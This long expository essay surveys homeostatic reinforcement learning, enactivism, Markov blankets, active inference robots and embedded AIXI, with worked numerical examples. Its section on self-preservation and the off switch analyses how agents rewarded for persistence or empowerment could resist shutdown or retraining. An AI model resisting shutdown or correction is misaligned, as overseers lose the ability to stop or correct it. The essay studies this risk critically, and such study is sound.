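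Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with any discounting at all, a policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set point, and vice versa. Their proof uses continuous time. In discrete steps, we can substitute the definition of reward into the discounted total and collect the terms for each moment:

Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The animal can't change its starting drive D₀, so it can raise the total on the left only by lowering the sum of later deviations on the right. For the first path, the total is 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.9. If γ is 1, the second term is zero and the animal has no reason to hurry.

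Keramati and Gutkin offer this to explain why animals discount future rewards. The explanation depends on defining reward as a reduction in drive. If the reward at each step were the negative of the current deviation, an animal that added up its rewards over a fixed period would prefer the first path even without discounting.

The theory also accounts for responses that come before any disturbance. In an earlier experiment, animals received a distinctive signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. It could only warm up or do nothing, so the simulation shows that this kind of reward is enough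 to produce anticipation, but not that animals' brains compute it.

None of this requires a new formalism. The modeller adds the internal variables to the state and defines a particular reward function. A later paper, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, keeps the usual discounted objective and explicitly treats the body's internal dynamics as part of the environment.

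### Who chooses the set point

An enactivist can answer that somebody still has to choose the number 37. If an engineer chose 30 instead, the agent would pursue 30 just as persistently, even if its body stopped working there. By Froese and Ziemke's reasoning, the drive is another input that has meaning only for the designer.

Animals inherit their set points, so they don't choose them either. Froese and Ziemke respond that natural selection can only act on organisms that already maintain themselves, so it can't be the original source of self-maintenance. Their argument concerns where standards come from, and it doesn't lead to different equations. If a robot and an animal have the same states, actions, observations and rewards, and the same transition and observation probabilities, they have the same POMDP, regardless of whether a designer, evolution or the agent's own metabolism produced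 the reward function.

In this respect, the enactivist objection is about where the objective comes from rather than the form of the model. Froese and Ziemke agree that robots have at least partly reproduced the function of an animal's needs, and deny only that these needs matter to the robots. They report that enactivists disagree about whether a computer simulation of a self-producing system would itself be self-producing.

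But the example also shows that a body can stay at its set point without being viable. Suppose the animal dies at 37 degrees and somebody keeps the carcass at that temperature. Its drive stays at zero, so the formula gives it the same reward as a healthy animal. For death to affect the reward, the modeller has to add a variable for whether the body still works and decide how bad it is when it doesn't.

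An engineer can choose any set point for a robot's battery temperature, but the battery's chemistry determines when it catches fire. That limit is part of the transition probabilities whether or not the reward refers to it. If the engineer searched for the set point that makes the battery last longest, the body would determine the result, but the engineer would still have chosen the aim of making the battery last.

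### Writing mortality into a POMDP

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues try to bring more of the enactivist view into reinforcement learning. They start from an ordinary POMDP and divide the agent into sensors that turn a state into an observation, a policy that turns the observation into an intention, and actuators that turn the intention into an action.

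Their first condition is that all three parts belong to the environment's state, so events in the environment can change them. On a robot arm, dust can blur the camera, heat can corrupt the chip that runs the policy, and wear can weaken a gear. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent "sensitive" to states that change its parts. Ordinary learning programs are slightly sensitive, because experience alters their parameters, but events in the simulation usually can't change their sensors, available actions or learning rules.

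The second condition is mortality. Without effort, the agent drifts towards terminal states, in which nothing it does has any effect. In most simulations, a terminal state only ends an episode, and the program then resets the world. Somebody rescues Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot when its battery dies, but a mortal agent gets no such help. A mortal agent's "health" is the probability that it will stay out of terminal states over some period.

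Christov-Moore and colleagues define these conditions in words, but the first is easy to write in the notation used for the robot arm's run. Let θ stand for the numbers that determine the controller's policy. If θ belongs to the state, each step contributes

π(a | o, θ) · T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An event such as a falling crate can now change θ, and with it the policy. The modeller has again used state augmentation, but here it changes what choosing the best policy means. In an ordinary POMDP, a policy can specify any action after any observation. Here, the current θ determines how the machine acts, so the only free choice is the designer's choice of the starting θ. The best design is the controller that performs best given everything that will happen to it. Russell and Subramanian also gave the choice to the designer, but they assumed that the machine itself would not change.

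This is a formal difference, but it comes from the agent being part of its environment, not from having a body. A program that trades shares is also part of its environment, because somebody can edit its code. Mortality alone doesn't require a new formal model, since POMDPs can already include states that the agent can't leave.

Vulnerability and mortality also don't guarantee a drive to maintain oneself, although Christov-Moore and colleagues write that the two conditions "necessitate" one. Froese and Ziemke discuss a target-seeking torpedo, which uses sensors and a steering rule to head straight towards its own destruction. The torpedo is vulnerable and mortal, but it has no drive to survive because nobody gave it one.

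Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a drive to maximise empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about within a given time. A robot that can reach any of eight positions has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If a jammed wheel leaves it only two positions, it has 1 bit, and if it breaks down completely, it has none. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore avoids terminal states without needing a set point or a separate penalty for death. But somebody still has to choose empowerment as the objective and decide the time over which to measure it, and that time strongly affects what the agent does.

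### Generalisation and care

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect such agents to cope better with unfamiliar situations. To keep its options open for a long time, an agent needs to know what causes what, including how its own sensors and motors might fail, and this knowledge should be useful in more situations than habits learned for one task. Sensitivity should help too, because an agent whose parts can change can adapt more radically, although the changes may harm it.

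Christov-Moore and colleagues base their argument about care on the fact that other agents can open up or close off one's future options. If two robots can each reach a charger only with the other's help, each has a reason to keep the other working. They add that an embedded agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world, and may come to treat whatever responds reliably to it, including a partner, as part of the self it tries to preserve.

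Both arguments are theoretical. The 2025 paper reports no new experiments and relies on earlier simulations. In one, agents that used their internal state to switch between behaviours did better than agents without this mechanism, particularly in complex environments. In another, agents that maximised the variety of their future actions and states went straight to food when their energy was low and explored more freely otherwise. These results support the claim that internal needs can organise behaviour, but the simulations did not test whether mortal agents generalise better.

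The evidence on care points partly the other way. In a 2024 simulation by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, two agents both had to regulate their internal state to survive. Christov-Moore and colleagues report that agents helped their partner only when its deviation from its set point was part of their own drive, and not when they could merely observe its condition.

A small example shows why. Suppose two robots both have a set point of 10 units of energy. One has 9 and the other 5, so with squared distances their drives are 1 and 25. If the first robot gives away a unit, its own drive rises to 4 and its partner's falls to 16. The first robot loses 3 by its own drive alone. If its drive also includes its partner's, multiplied by a weight *w*, the reward for giving is

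(1 − 4) + w · (25 − 16) = 9w − 3

The robot shares its energy only if *w* is greater than one third. In this example, care depends on *w*, which the designer chooses. Its value doesn't follow from the fact that both robots can run out of energy.

Repeated dealings could make sharing worthwhile without such a term, if the partner later returned the favour. Christov-Moore and colleagues have this kind of interdependence in mind. But they also hope to use these agents to care for elderly people, and a bedridden person may have little to offer a robot in return. The robot has no reason to help the people who most need help unless it has come to treat them as part of itself, and no cited experiment tests whether that happens.

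### Self-preservation and the off switch

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They suggest that a vulnerable agent may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. They also expect an agent that has learned how damaging irreversible actions are to avoid drastic gambles. They offer no experimental evidence on how safe either kind of agent is.

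The argument about irreversibility also works against them. They describe a terminal state as infinitely irreversible from the agent's own point of view, so a cautious agent of this kind would want to avoid permanent shutdown most of all. An empowerment-maximising robot loses all its options when somebody switches it off for good. It has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it also gives enough weight to people's options, which include stopping the robot.

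A set-point agent's incentive to avoid being switched off depends on its current condition and on how the designer scores the off state. Suppose switching off the agent in the temperature example freezes its temperature and ends all rewards. At 39 degrees, the agent loses the 3.9 in reward it would have earned by cooling down, but at 37 it loses nothing if it expects to stay there. If the designer instead gives the off state a drive of 100, the agent at 37 loses 100 when someone switches it off.

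Ordinary reward maximisers can also have a reason to preserve themselves. If a robot collects one can per step and gets a reward of 1 for each, its future rewards are worth 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, and it loses all of them if it stops working. Self-preservation can therefore arise as a means to almost any goal that takes time. An agent with self-preservation as its goal would still try to survive when it had no cans left to collect.

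How easily people can stop or correct an agent also depends on what it maintains. Of Rafiee and Sutton's three candidates, keeping the battery charged is routine and compatible with obeying a stop command. But an agent that protects its learned skills might resist retraining, which is how engineers usually correct mistakes.

Froese and Ziemke note that it is useful to engineers that a robot does not fall apart when it runs out of power. Engineers can stop it, inspect it, repair it and start it again. A machine with full enactive autonomy would exist only through its own activity, as a cell does, so every emergency stop would destroy it. For most purposes, designers can get the practical benefits of self-maintenance by having a robot monitor its battery and joints. They can still score the off state as neutral and keep the stop mechanism outside the learned policy.

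## Active inference and agents defined by a statistical boundary

Enactivists start from an organism that keeps itself apart from its surroundings, but their account gives no equation for where the organism ends. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed one. According to his free energy principle, anything that persists has a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside statistically independent of those outside. The inside will then look as if it is inferring the state of the world outside. If Friston is right, persistence would give an agent a goal, and statistics could determine where the agent ends. Abel and colleagues think instead that this boundary depends on the observer's frame.

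### Independence given the blanket

For an unheated hut, let *x*, *w* and *y* be the temperatures of the outside air, the wall and the inside air, each measured as a deviation from its own average. Suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with the following inverse covariance matrix.

| | Outside | Wall | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside** | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Wall** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Inside** | 0 | −1 | 2 |

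In a normal distribution, a zero in this matrix means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. The wall is therefore a Markov blanket between outside and inside. Inverting the matrix gives the ordinary variances and covariances.

| | Outside | Wall | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside** | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Wall** | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Inside** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

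Outside and inside have a covariance of 1/4, so warm weather suggests a warm hut. For someone who already knows the temperature of the wall, the covariance is

cov(x, y | w) = 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) / 1 = 0

An outdoor thermometer would no longer improve that person's estimate of the indoor temperature.

A simple physical process produces these numbers. Heat flows equally easily in both directions between the wall and the air on either side, and the air on each side also drifts back to its average:

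dx/dt = w − 2x + noise

dw/dt = x + y − 2w + noise

dy/dt = w − 2y + noise

With independent noise of equal and suitable strength, the temperatures settle into the distribution above.

### From a blanket to inference

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, considers ergodic systems, in which the share of time spent in each state settles to a fixed value in the long run. He uses that share as the state's probability. He then argues that if forces act only over short distances, whatever lies between two distant parts of a system will form a Markov blanket. A cell's surface may be a Markov blanket, but a candle flame has none because the gas streaming from its surface destroys any pattern almost at once.

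Friston divides the blanket into sensory and active states. External states influence the sensory states, which influence the internal states. Internal states influence the active states, which influence the external states. In a robot, the sensory states might be camera readings and the active states might be motor torques. The hut's wall can't be divided this way because both sides affect it directly.

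The next step concerns how such a system moves. On average it drifts towards its more probable states, while also circling among equally probable ones. The internal states have no direct contact with the outside, so their average motion can depend only on the blanket and on what the blanket implies about the outside. An observer can therefore attribute to each internal state a belief *q* about the external states, and describe the internal motion as reducing a quantity called variational free energy. Its usual form is

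F = −ln p(blanket) + KL[ q(external) ‖ p(external | blanket) ]

The first term, the surprise, is large when the blanket is in an improbable state. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the attributed belief with the one Bayes' rule would give, and is zero when they match.

If the hut's wall is w degrees warmer than average, the best estimate for the air outside is w/2 degrees above average, with a variance of 1/2. For a wall 2 degrees warmer than average, the estimate is 1 degree above average. Let an indoor temperature of *y* stand for the belief that the outdoor temperature is about *y*, with the same variance. The divergence is then (y − w/2)², and its slope with respect to *y* is 2y − w. According to the hut's equations, *y* changes on average by w − 2y, which is the negative of that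 slope. Apart from the noise, the indoor temperature therefore moves down the slope of the free energy, as an estimate of the outdoor temperature would if it were being corrected.

The same calculation works with *x* and *y* exchanged, so the outdoor air can equally be read as estimating the hut's temperature. Nobody would call the hut or the air an agent. Friston writes only that internal states "will appear to" infer, and even a hut fits that description. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, defend the principle but accept that it also covers swinging pendulums and steam-engine governors, which they call cases of "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions by their expected effect on its future, as a simulated bacterium does when it learns to move towards nutrients.

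### What the principle now assumes

Friston's 2013 paper presented lifelike self-organisation as almost inevitable. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) instead ask what things must do if they exist. They define a "thing" by conditional independence, so every thing has a Markov blanket by definition. They compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which lets a physicist calculate a particular ball's path but is not a guide to throwing one. On their account, the free energy principle is not falsifiable as mathematics. They hold that a researcher makes a falsifiable claim only by committing to a specific model of a specific system.

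The conditions have also become more explicit. According to Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, a 2023 statement by Friston and others requires three things:

- The whole system has a steady state, so the probabilities of its states do not change over time.
- Inside and outside are independent given the blanket in that steady state.
- A smooth function connects the expected internal state with the expected external state for each state of the blanket.

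The hut satisfies all three, since both expected temperatures are w/2. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) sets out another version of the theory, which replaces momentary states with whole histories. This version requires inside and outside to be independent given the blanket's path over time.

### Scoring a plan by risk and ambiguity

Researchers who build agents on these ideas call their method active inference. The agent has a model of its environment, usually a POMDP, and chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write this as the sum of two terms:

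G(plan) = KL[ predicted states ‖ preferred states ] + average H( observations | state )

The first term is called risk and the second ambiguity. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so ambiguity is high when the agent's sensors would give unreliable readings in the states it expects to reach. The designer states preferences as probabilities instead of supplying a reward function, and gives high probabilities to the states the agent should be in.

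For a robot arm, the designer might give a probability of 0.99 to "placed" and 0.01 to "dropped". A slow swing never drops the part, and a fast swing drops it one time in five. The arm can put the part in view of the camera or behind the gripper, where the camera is equally likely to report success or failure whatever happened. The scores below use natural logarithms.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
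|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, in view | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Fast, in view | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Slow, out of view | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The arm would choose to work in view and drop a fifth of the parts rather than work out of view and place them all. An agent that maximised expected reward would value the view only if the information helped it get more reward later.

Risk also differs from expected reward, in a way that matters to anyone specifying preferences. Suppose the designer is willing to tolerate some drops and sets the preferred probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The slow swing now has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. The fast swing has a risk of

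0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04

The arm therefore chooses the fast swing. The divergence penalises too few drops as well as too many, so the arm treats a drop rate of 10 per cent as a target rather than a ceiling. No assignment of utilities to "placed" and "dropped" could produce this choice. The expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its outcomes, so a utility maximiser never prefers the gamble to both of the certain outcomes.

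This does depart from the standard model's rule of choice, but it has no special connection with bodies. Da Costa and colleagues recommend expected free energy for uses such as robot-assisted surgery because it steers agents away from outcomes they disfavour. That holds only if the designer makes harmful outcomes improbable enough in the preferences. For example, a surgeon might accept a 1 per cent rate of some complication but would not want a robot to aim for that rate.

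### Rewriting reinforcement learning

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* also claims that any reinforcement learning algorithm meeting certain assumptions can be rewritten as active inference. A related form of expected free energy makes the overlap visible. *Active Inference with People* (2026) gives it as

G = −(expected information gain) − E[ log p\*(outcome) ]

where p\* is the preferred probability. If the reward for an outcome is log p\*, the second term is ordinary expected reward with its sign reversed, and the first is a bonus for learning something. A POMDP can include the bonus if the modeller lets the reward depend on the agent's belief as well as on the state. The states, actions and observations stay the same. *Active Inference* (2026), a proposal for assessing agency in AI systems, likewise describes these models as POMDPs that are close in spirit to reinforcement learning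 but specify no reward function.

Da Costa and colleagues argue that the new objective leads to better behaviour, and illustrate this with a small maze. The agent starts in the middle and makes two moves. One upper arm pays 1,000 dollars for each step spent there and the other costs 1,000 dollars per step. A cue at the bottom shows which is which. Their active inference agent visits the cue and then collects 1,000 dollars for certain. Their reward maximiser calculates that every first move has an expected reward of zero, so it picks one at random and sometimes stays where it is.

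That reward maximiser looks only one step ahead, whereas an optimal POMDP policy maximises the total over both steps.

| First move | Possible totals with the best second move | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0 |
| Visit the cue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Try an upper arm | 0 or 2,000 | 1,000 |

A reward maximiser that plans ahead never stays in the middle, even without a bonus for information. It differs from the active inference agent only because it is indifferent between the cue and the gamble. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the rewards, including raising the loss to 1,001 dollars, makes the reward maximiser behave like their agent. They object that nothing determines whether the loss should be 1,001 or 1,005 dollars, and that tuning rewards by hand is impractical in complex environments. The designer of an active inference agent has the same problem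 when setting preferred probabilities, as in the example of the arm that aims to drop parts.

The proof behind the rewriting claim assumes a "precise agent", whose observations and actions follow with certainty from a sufficiently detailed description of the environment's path. The proof starts from the probability that the agent will take a series of actions given its history, and rearranges this into an expected free energy. The "preferences" in the result are the probabilities of what will happen given that history, so an agent that regularly walks off cliffs counts as preferring to do so. The ambiguity, one of the two terms in the expected free energy, is zero under this assumption because no uncertainty about observations remains once the environment's path is known.

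The claim is therefore best read as a result about how an agent can be described. Within its assumptions, some set of predictions and preferences fits a given agent's behaviour, much as inverse reinforcement learning can always find a reward that fits. In practice, active inference adds a particular objective, which combines goals and exploration in the same units and depends on the whole distribution of predicted outcomes.

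### Objections to the derivation

In a 2021 technical critique of Friston's 2013 argument, Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai gave counterexamples to the argument's central lemma as originally stated. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) summarises one of their findings, that the literature presents two independent conditions as a single Markov blanket. The first condition is that inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. The second is that they are statistically independent given the blanket's present state.

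A change to the hut shows how the conditions come apart. Let the outside air warm the wall and the wall warm the inside, with nothing flowing back:

dx/dt = −x + noise

dw/dt = x − w + noise

dy/dt = w − y + noise

The outside still reaches the inside only through the wall. With the same noise as before, the steady state gives

cov(x, y | w) = 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8) / (3/2) = −1/24

so the wall's present temperature is not a Markov blanket. The indoor air also reflects how warm the wall was earlier, which its present temperature doesn't record. The remaining correlation is only about −0.04, but the derivation assumed that it was zero.

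Later versions of the theory either assume the independence outright, as the three conditions do, or use histories. Someone who knew the wall's whole past would gain nothing from also knowing the outdoor temperature, so the version based on paths applies to the altered hut. Both approaches give up the original idea that short-range forces are enough to produce a blanket at each moment.

### How few systems qualify

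In 2022, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues studied how common such blankets are in weakly coupled linear systems with noise. According to Pearson's summary, most of these systems have no blanket, and a system needs a sparse pattern of connections to have one. Kiverstein and colleagues report a further conclusion, that the mathematics fits only systems whose interactions with their environment are symmetrical. Of the two huts, only the first meets this condition. This restriction is awkward for a theory of agents because Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition of agency requires an asymmetry, in which the agent regulates its exchanges with the environment.

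Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the principle's generality is an advantage, because the principle can approximately represent a wide range of systems. The approximation is good in the second hut. Whether it is good in something more like an organism is an empirical question, and Pearson tested it on a simulated chemical reaction he had described in 1993. The reaction forms round spots that take in one chemical and give out another. The spots grow, divide, compete for material and die, which makes them good candidates for meeting Friston's criteria.

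Pearson measured the concentration in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside the spot, for about 96,000 observations. He treated the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket. He then estimated how much information the core and the ring carry about each other, with the conditional mutual information that Zahedi and Ay use to measure morphological computation.

| What the observer already knows | Information shared by inside and outside (nats) |
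|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

Conditioning on a Markov blanket would reduce the statistical dependence between inside and outside to zero, but conditioning on the flow raises it by 73 per cent. The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so for a given flow, a higher concentration inside implies a higher one outside. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge lowers the dependence by only about a fifth.

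When Pearson thickened the blanket to include a band of the surrounding fluid about as wide as the spot's radius, almost no dependence remained between the spot and the fluid beyond the band. But he got the same result, with a thinner band, for patches of fluid that contained no spot. Statistical independence therefore didn't distinguish the lifelike objects from their surroundings.

Pearson acknowledges that his test used rough averages of each region at a single moment, and that his equations have no random noise, whereas Friston's theory assumes some. The result counts against a thin blanket around these spots but leaves open whether a blanket defined by histories would work better.

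### A tool for modelling or a boundary in the world

According to Pearson, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that the literature confuses two kinds of Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a feature of statistical models, where a modeller uses them to decide which variables to consult and which to ignore. Friston's blankets are supposed to be boundaries that govern how an organism and its environment influence each other.

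Some papers move freely between the two. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, claim that any living system is "a Markov blanketed system". *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* treats the cell membrane as an example and describes life as having evolved mechanisms to generate, maintain and repair Markov blankets. A cell can certainly repair its membrane. But conditional independence also depends on which variables the modeller includes and how precisely they are measured. If the thermometer in the hut's wall adds random error with a variance of 1, then for someone who knows only its reading, the covariance between outside and inside is

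1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) / 2 = 1/8

The measured wall is no longer a blanket, although the hut is just as it was.

Friston and colleagues' definition of a thing by conditional independence is a partial answer, because they don't claim to have discovered the boundary by other means. But the modeller must still choose the variables. Once they are chosen, the result is definite, as with Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, so the definition limits the observer's freedom without removing it. A robot arm may have one blanket at the motor torques and another at its outer casing, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is the edge of the agent.

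### Agents that change their own variables

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that the free energy principle does not capture what enactivists mean by a self-maintaining agent, although many authors have presented the principle and enactivism as complementary. Beer built the agent that catches falling circles, and Di Paolo introduced the enactive condition of adaptivity.

Part of their argument concerns self-production. A cell makes its own boundary, whereas a Markov blanket is only a pattern of statistical independence and need not be made by anything. The hut, for example, has a Markov blanket even though it did not make its own wall.

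The other part concerns time. A steady state has fixed variables and probabilities, but a living agent changes which variables matter, the limits on them and the laws that govern them, in ways that depend on its history. Kiverstein and colleagues list examples including embryo development, metamorphosis and skill learning. A caterpillar has no wings, so no single distribution over wing positions describes the insect throughout its life.

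Di Paolo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the theories are incompatible, and they do not object to using active inference models to analyse particular data. Kiverstein and colleagues, including Froese, who co-wrote *Enactive artificial intelligence*, respond that a system can keep returning close to certain states without ever settling in them, and that such a system could still learn in a way that depends on its history. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the models that would show this.

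Their reply works better for an agent that keeps changing its state than for one that acquires new kinds of state. A POMDP has the same difficulty with a robot that gains a motor, and in both frameworks the modeller can avoid this by listing the future variables in advance. The free energy principle therefore offers no advantage over a POMDP for bodies that grow.

### Robots that use active inference

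The method could still be useful to engineers even if the argument about persistence fails, because a robot can minimise expected free energy whether or not it has a Markov blanket. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) lists several earlier uses, including estimating the state of a quadcopter and controlling a seven-jointed arm that adapts when a person interferes with it.

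de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, makes the case from an engineer's point of view. He proposes to carry out the inference as many small local calculations, each triggered by new data. The robot can interrupt them at any time, so if time or power runs short it gets a rougher answer instead of none. This would address the problem of inference delay. But de Vries, who works at Eindhoven University of Technology, presents no benchmark comparisons, so the advantage is so far a prediction.

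In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) report scores for their own system, which they tested on a robot with a gripper. The robot had to move coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, or open and close the pot's lid. It learned from movements people demonstrated by remote control. One network learned to predict what the camera would show, at a fast and a slow timescale. Another compressed the demonstrated movements into 64 abstract actions, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan. The robot calculated the expected free energy of all 64 actions and carried out the one with the lowest.

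Fujii and Murata compared the system with two reduced versions of it and with their own implementation of a diffusion policy, a widely used way of imitating demonstrations. They ran each method through 140 trials with balls and 24 with the lid.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 70.7% |
| Without separate fast and slow timescales | 51.2% |
| Without planning over abstract actions | 37.2% |
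| Diffusion policy | 24.4% |

On CALVIN, a set of simulated tasks, the gap almost disappeared: the full system scored 37.5 per cent and the diffusion policy 34.8 per cent. The full system was much better at moving a slider and using a drawer, but it never switched the light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did 52.6 per cent of the time.

The reduced versions also minimise expected free energy. Their lower scores show that the two timescales and the abstract actions helped, but they say nothing about the objective itself. The test of exploration comes closer. Fujii and Murata put a blue ball in the pan and closed the pot, so the robot could not know whether the pot held a red ball. They then calculated scores for moving the blue ball to the dish, which was the goal, and for opening the lid to look. The score has the form

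G = −I + γD

where I is the expected information, D the squared distance between the predicted image and the goal image, and γ a weight that the designer sets. With γ at 100, moving the ball had the better score, and with γ at 0.0001, opening the lid did.

Solving for the two terms from the published scores gives an I of about 4.7 and a D of about 420 for moving the ball, and an I of about 6.3 and a D of about 1,450 for opening the lid. The robot therefore opens the lid to look inside the pot only if γ is below about 0.0015. With γ at 100, the information term contributes about 5 to a score of 42,100, so the robot is in effect only minimising its distance from the goal. Fujii and Murata acknowledge that they set γ by hand and did not test whether exploring helped the robot complete a task. A test of whether expected free energy is a better objective than reward would have to keep the same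 networks and abstract actions, remove only the information term, and give the robot a task that it cannot complete without looking under the lid.

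## AIXI placed inside the world it acts on

Fujii and Murata had to set by hand how much their robot should value information. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a standard for general intelligence, needs no such setting because it seeks information only as far as doing so raises its expected reward. It plans with a mixture of all computable environments, so it needs very few assumptions about the one it is in. But it acts on that environment from outside and has no hardware to damage. Researchers have since tried to place AIXI inside its world, where every real robot's controller is.

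### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI sends out an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take the actions as input and produce the observations and rewards as output. A program *q* has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves its weight. Demski and Garrabrant give the rule for choosing the action at step *k* when the last step is *m*:

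aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) { (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)) }

The brackets after each operator show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program that would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ when run on a universal Turing machine *U*, an idealised computer that can run any program. This excludes programs whose output contradicts what AIXI has already observed. Maxima and sums alternate because AIXI plans a separate later action for everything it might observe before then.

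Suppose a robot arm has two parts left to place, and only two programs still fit everything it has observed. Both predict that a slow swing places a part, for a reward of 7. A 10-bit program predicts that a fast swing also places the part, for a reward of 10, while a 12-bit program predicts that a fast swing drops it, for a reward of −10. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives it a probability of 0.8. The expected reward of a fast swing is therefore 6, as it was for the arm in the first section. If only one part were left, AIXI would choose the slow swing.

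With two parts left, a fast first swing also reveals which program is right. AIXI can then use another fast swing if the first succeeded and a slow one if it failed, so the plan is worth

6 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 15.4

Two slow swings are worth 14, so AIXI tries the fast swing first. It explores here without any separate bonus for information.

Over AIXI's lifetime, the total error of its predictions exceeds that of any program in the mixture by at most a fixed amount, which is 10 bits for a 10-bit program. This holds even if the world is not computable. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions are weaker, because they require the true environment to be in the mixture. Program lengths also depend on the choice of reference machine *U*, and the next section covers an objection based on this.

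### The anvil problem

In the planning formula, the programs take actions as inputs and do not compute them. Until the last step, every program needs the next action before it can continue. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to change their brain.

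Critics call one consequence the anvil problem. Suppose AIXI ran on a computer beside the robot arm, and the arm could drop an anvil on that computer. AIXI can consider a program that predicts a black camera image and zero reward at every step after the anvil falls. But under that hypothesis AIXI still chooses an action at each of those steps, and its actions have no effect. It has no hypothesis in which it stops existing. AIXI is also uncomputable, so no program in its mixture can contain a machine that computes its choices. It therefore could not correctly conclude that the computer beside the arm was making its decisions, however closely it studied that computer.

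AIXI can represent how a computable hardware fault would affect its observations and rewards, so the usual claim that it cannot represent the destruction of its own hardware needs some qualification. If heat corrupts the chip so that it sends "fast" whenever it should send "slow", an environment program can reproduce the effect by changing "slow" to "fast" after it receives the command. A program can reproduce any computable fault by ignoring AIXI's commands and simulating the faulty controller instead. However, AIXI still represents the fault as a fact about the environment, like a POMDP with a variable for whether the controller is intact.

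AIXI also has to learn which of these hypotheses is true. It can learn about a chip that occasionally swaps commands by watching what the arm does, but it can't learn from experience that an anvil would destroy its computer, because it would receive no observations afterwards. It could see anvils crush other machines, but this helps only if the programs it favours represent its own link to the world as another machine. Demski and Garrabrant write that AIXI models its environment as having a slot for the agent, and physics doesn't contain such a slot.

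### What changes for an agent with hardware

According to Demski and Garrabrant, an embedded agent lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. All of this is true of a robot's controller. For example, the currents that drive the arm may also heat the chip, so a command can affect the controller without going through its camera or other sensors.

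The controller's size matters because a Bayesian learner begins with complete hypotheses about its environment and discards those that the evidence contradicts. A chip in a factory cannot store even one complete description of the factory, since the description would have to include the chip and everything on it. If the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses, its beliefs may oscillate forever, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be wrong.

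A controller that can read its own program may also be able to work out what it will do, and this interferes with choosing. Suppose the robot is certain that it won't take action A. The probability of dropping the part if it did is

P(drop | A) = P(drop and A) / P(A) = 0/0

and the robot has no value to compare with that of the action it expects to take. Logic can produce a worse result. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take 5 dollars or 10 and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it searches for long enough, it finds a proof that taking the 10 would bring nothing, and takes the 5. The proof is valid, because the agent does not in fact take the 10, and a false premise implies anything.

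Because the controller consists of ordinary parts, an anvil can crush it, but the robot can also repair or upgrade it. Demski and Garrabrant consider it an open problem how an agent can improve its own reasoning while making sure that the new version keeps its goals.

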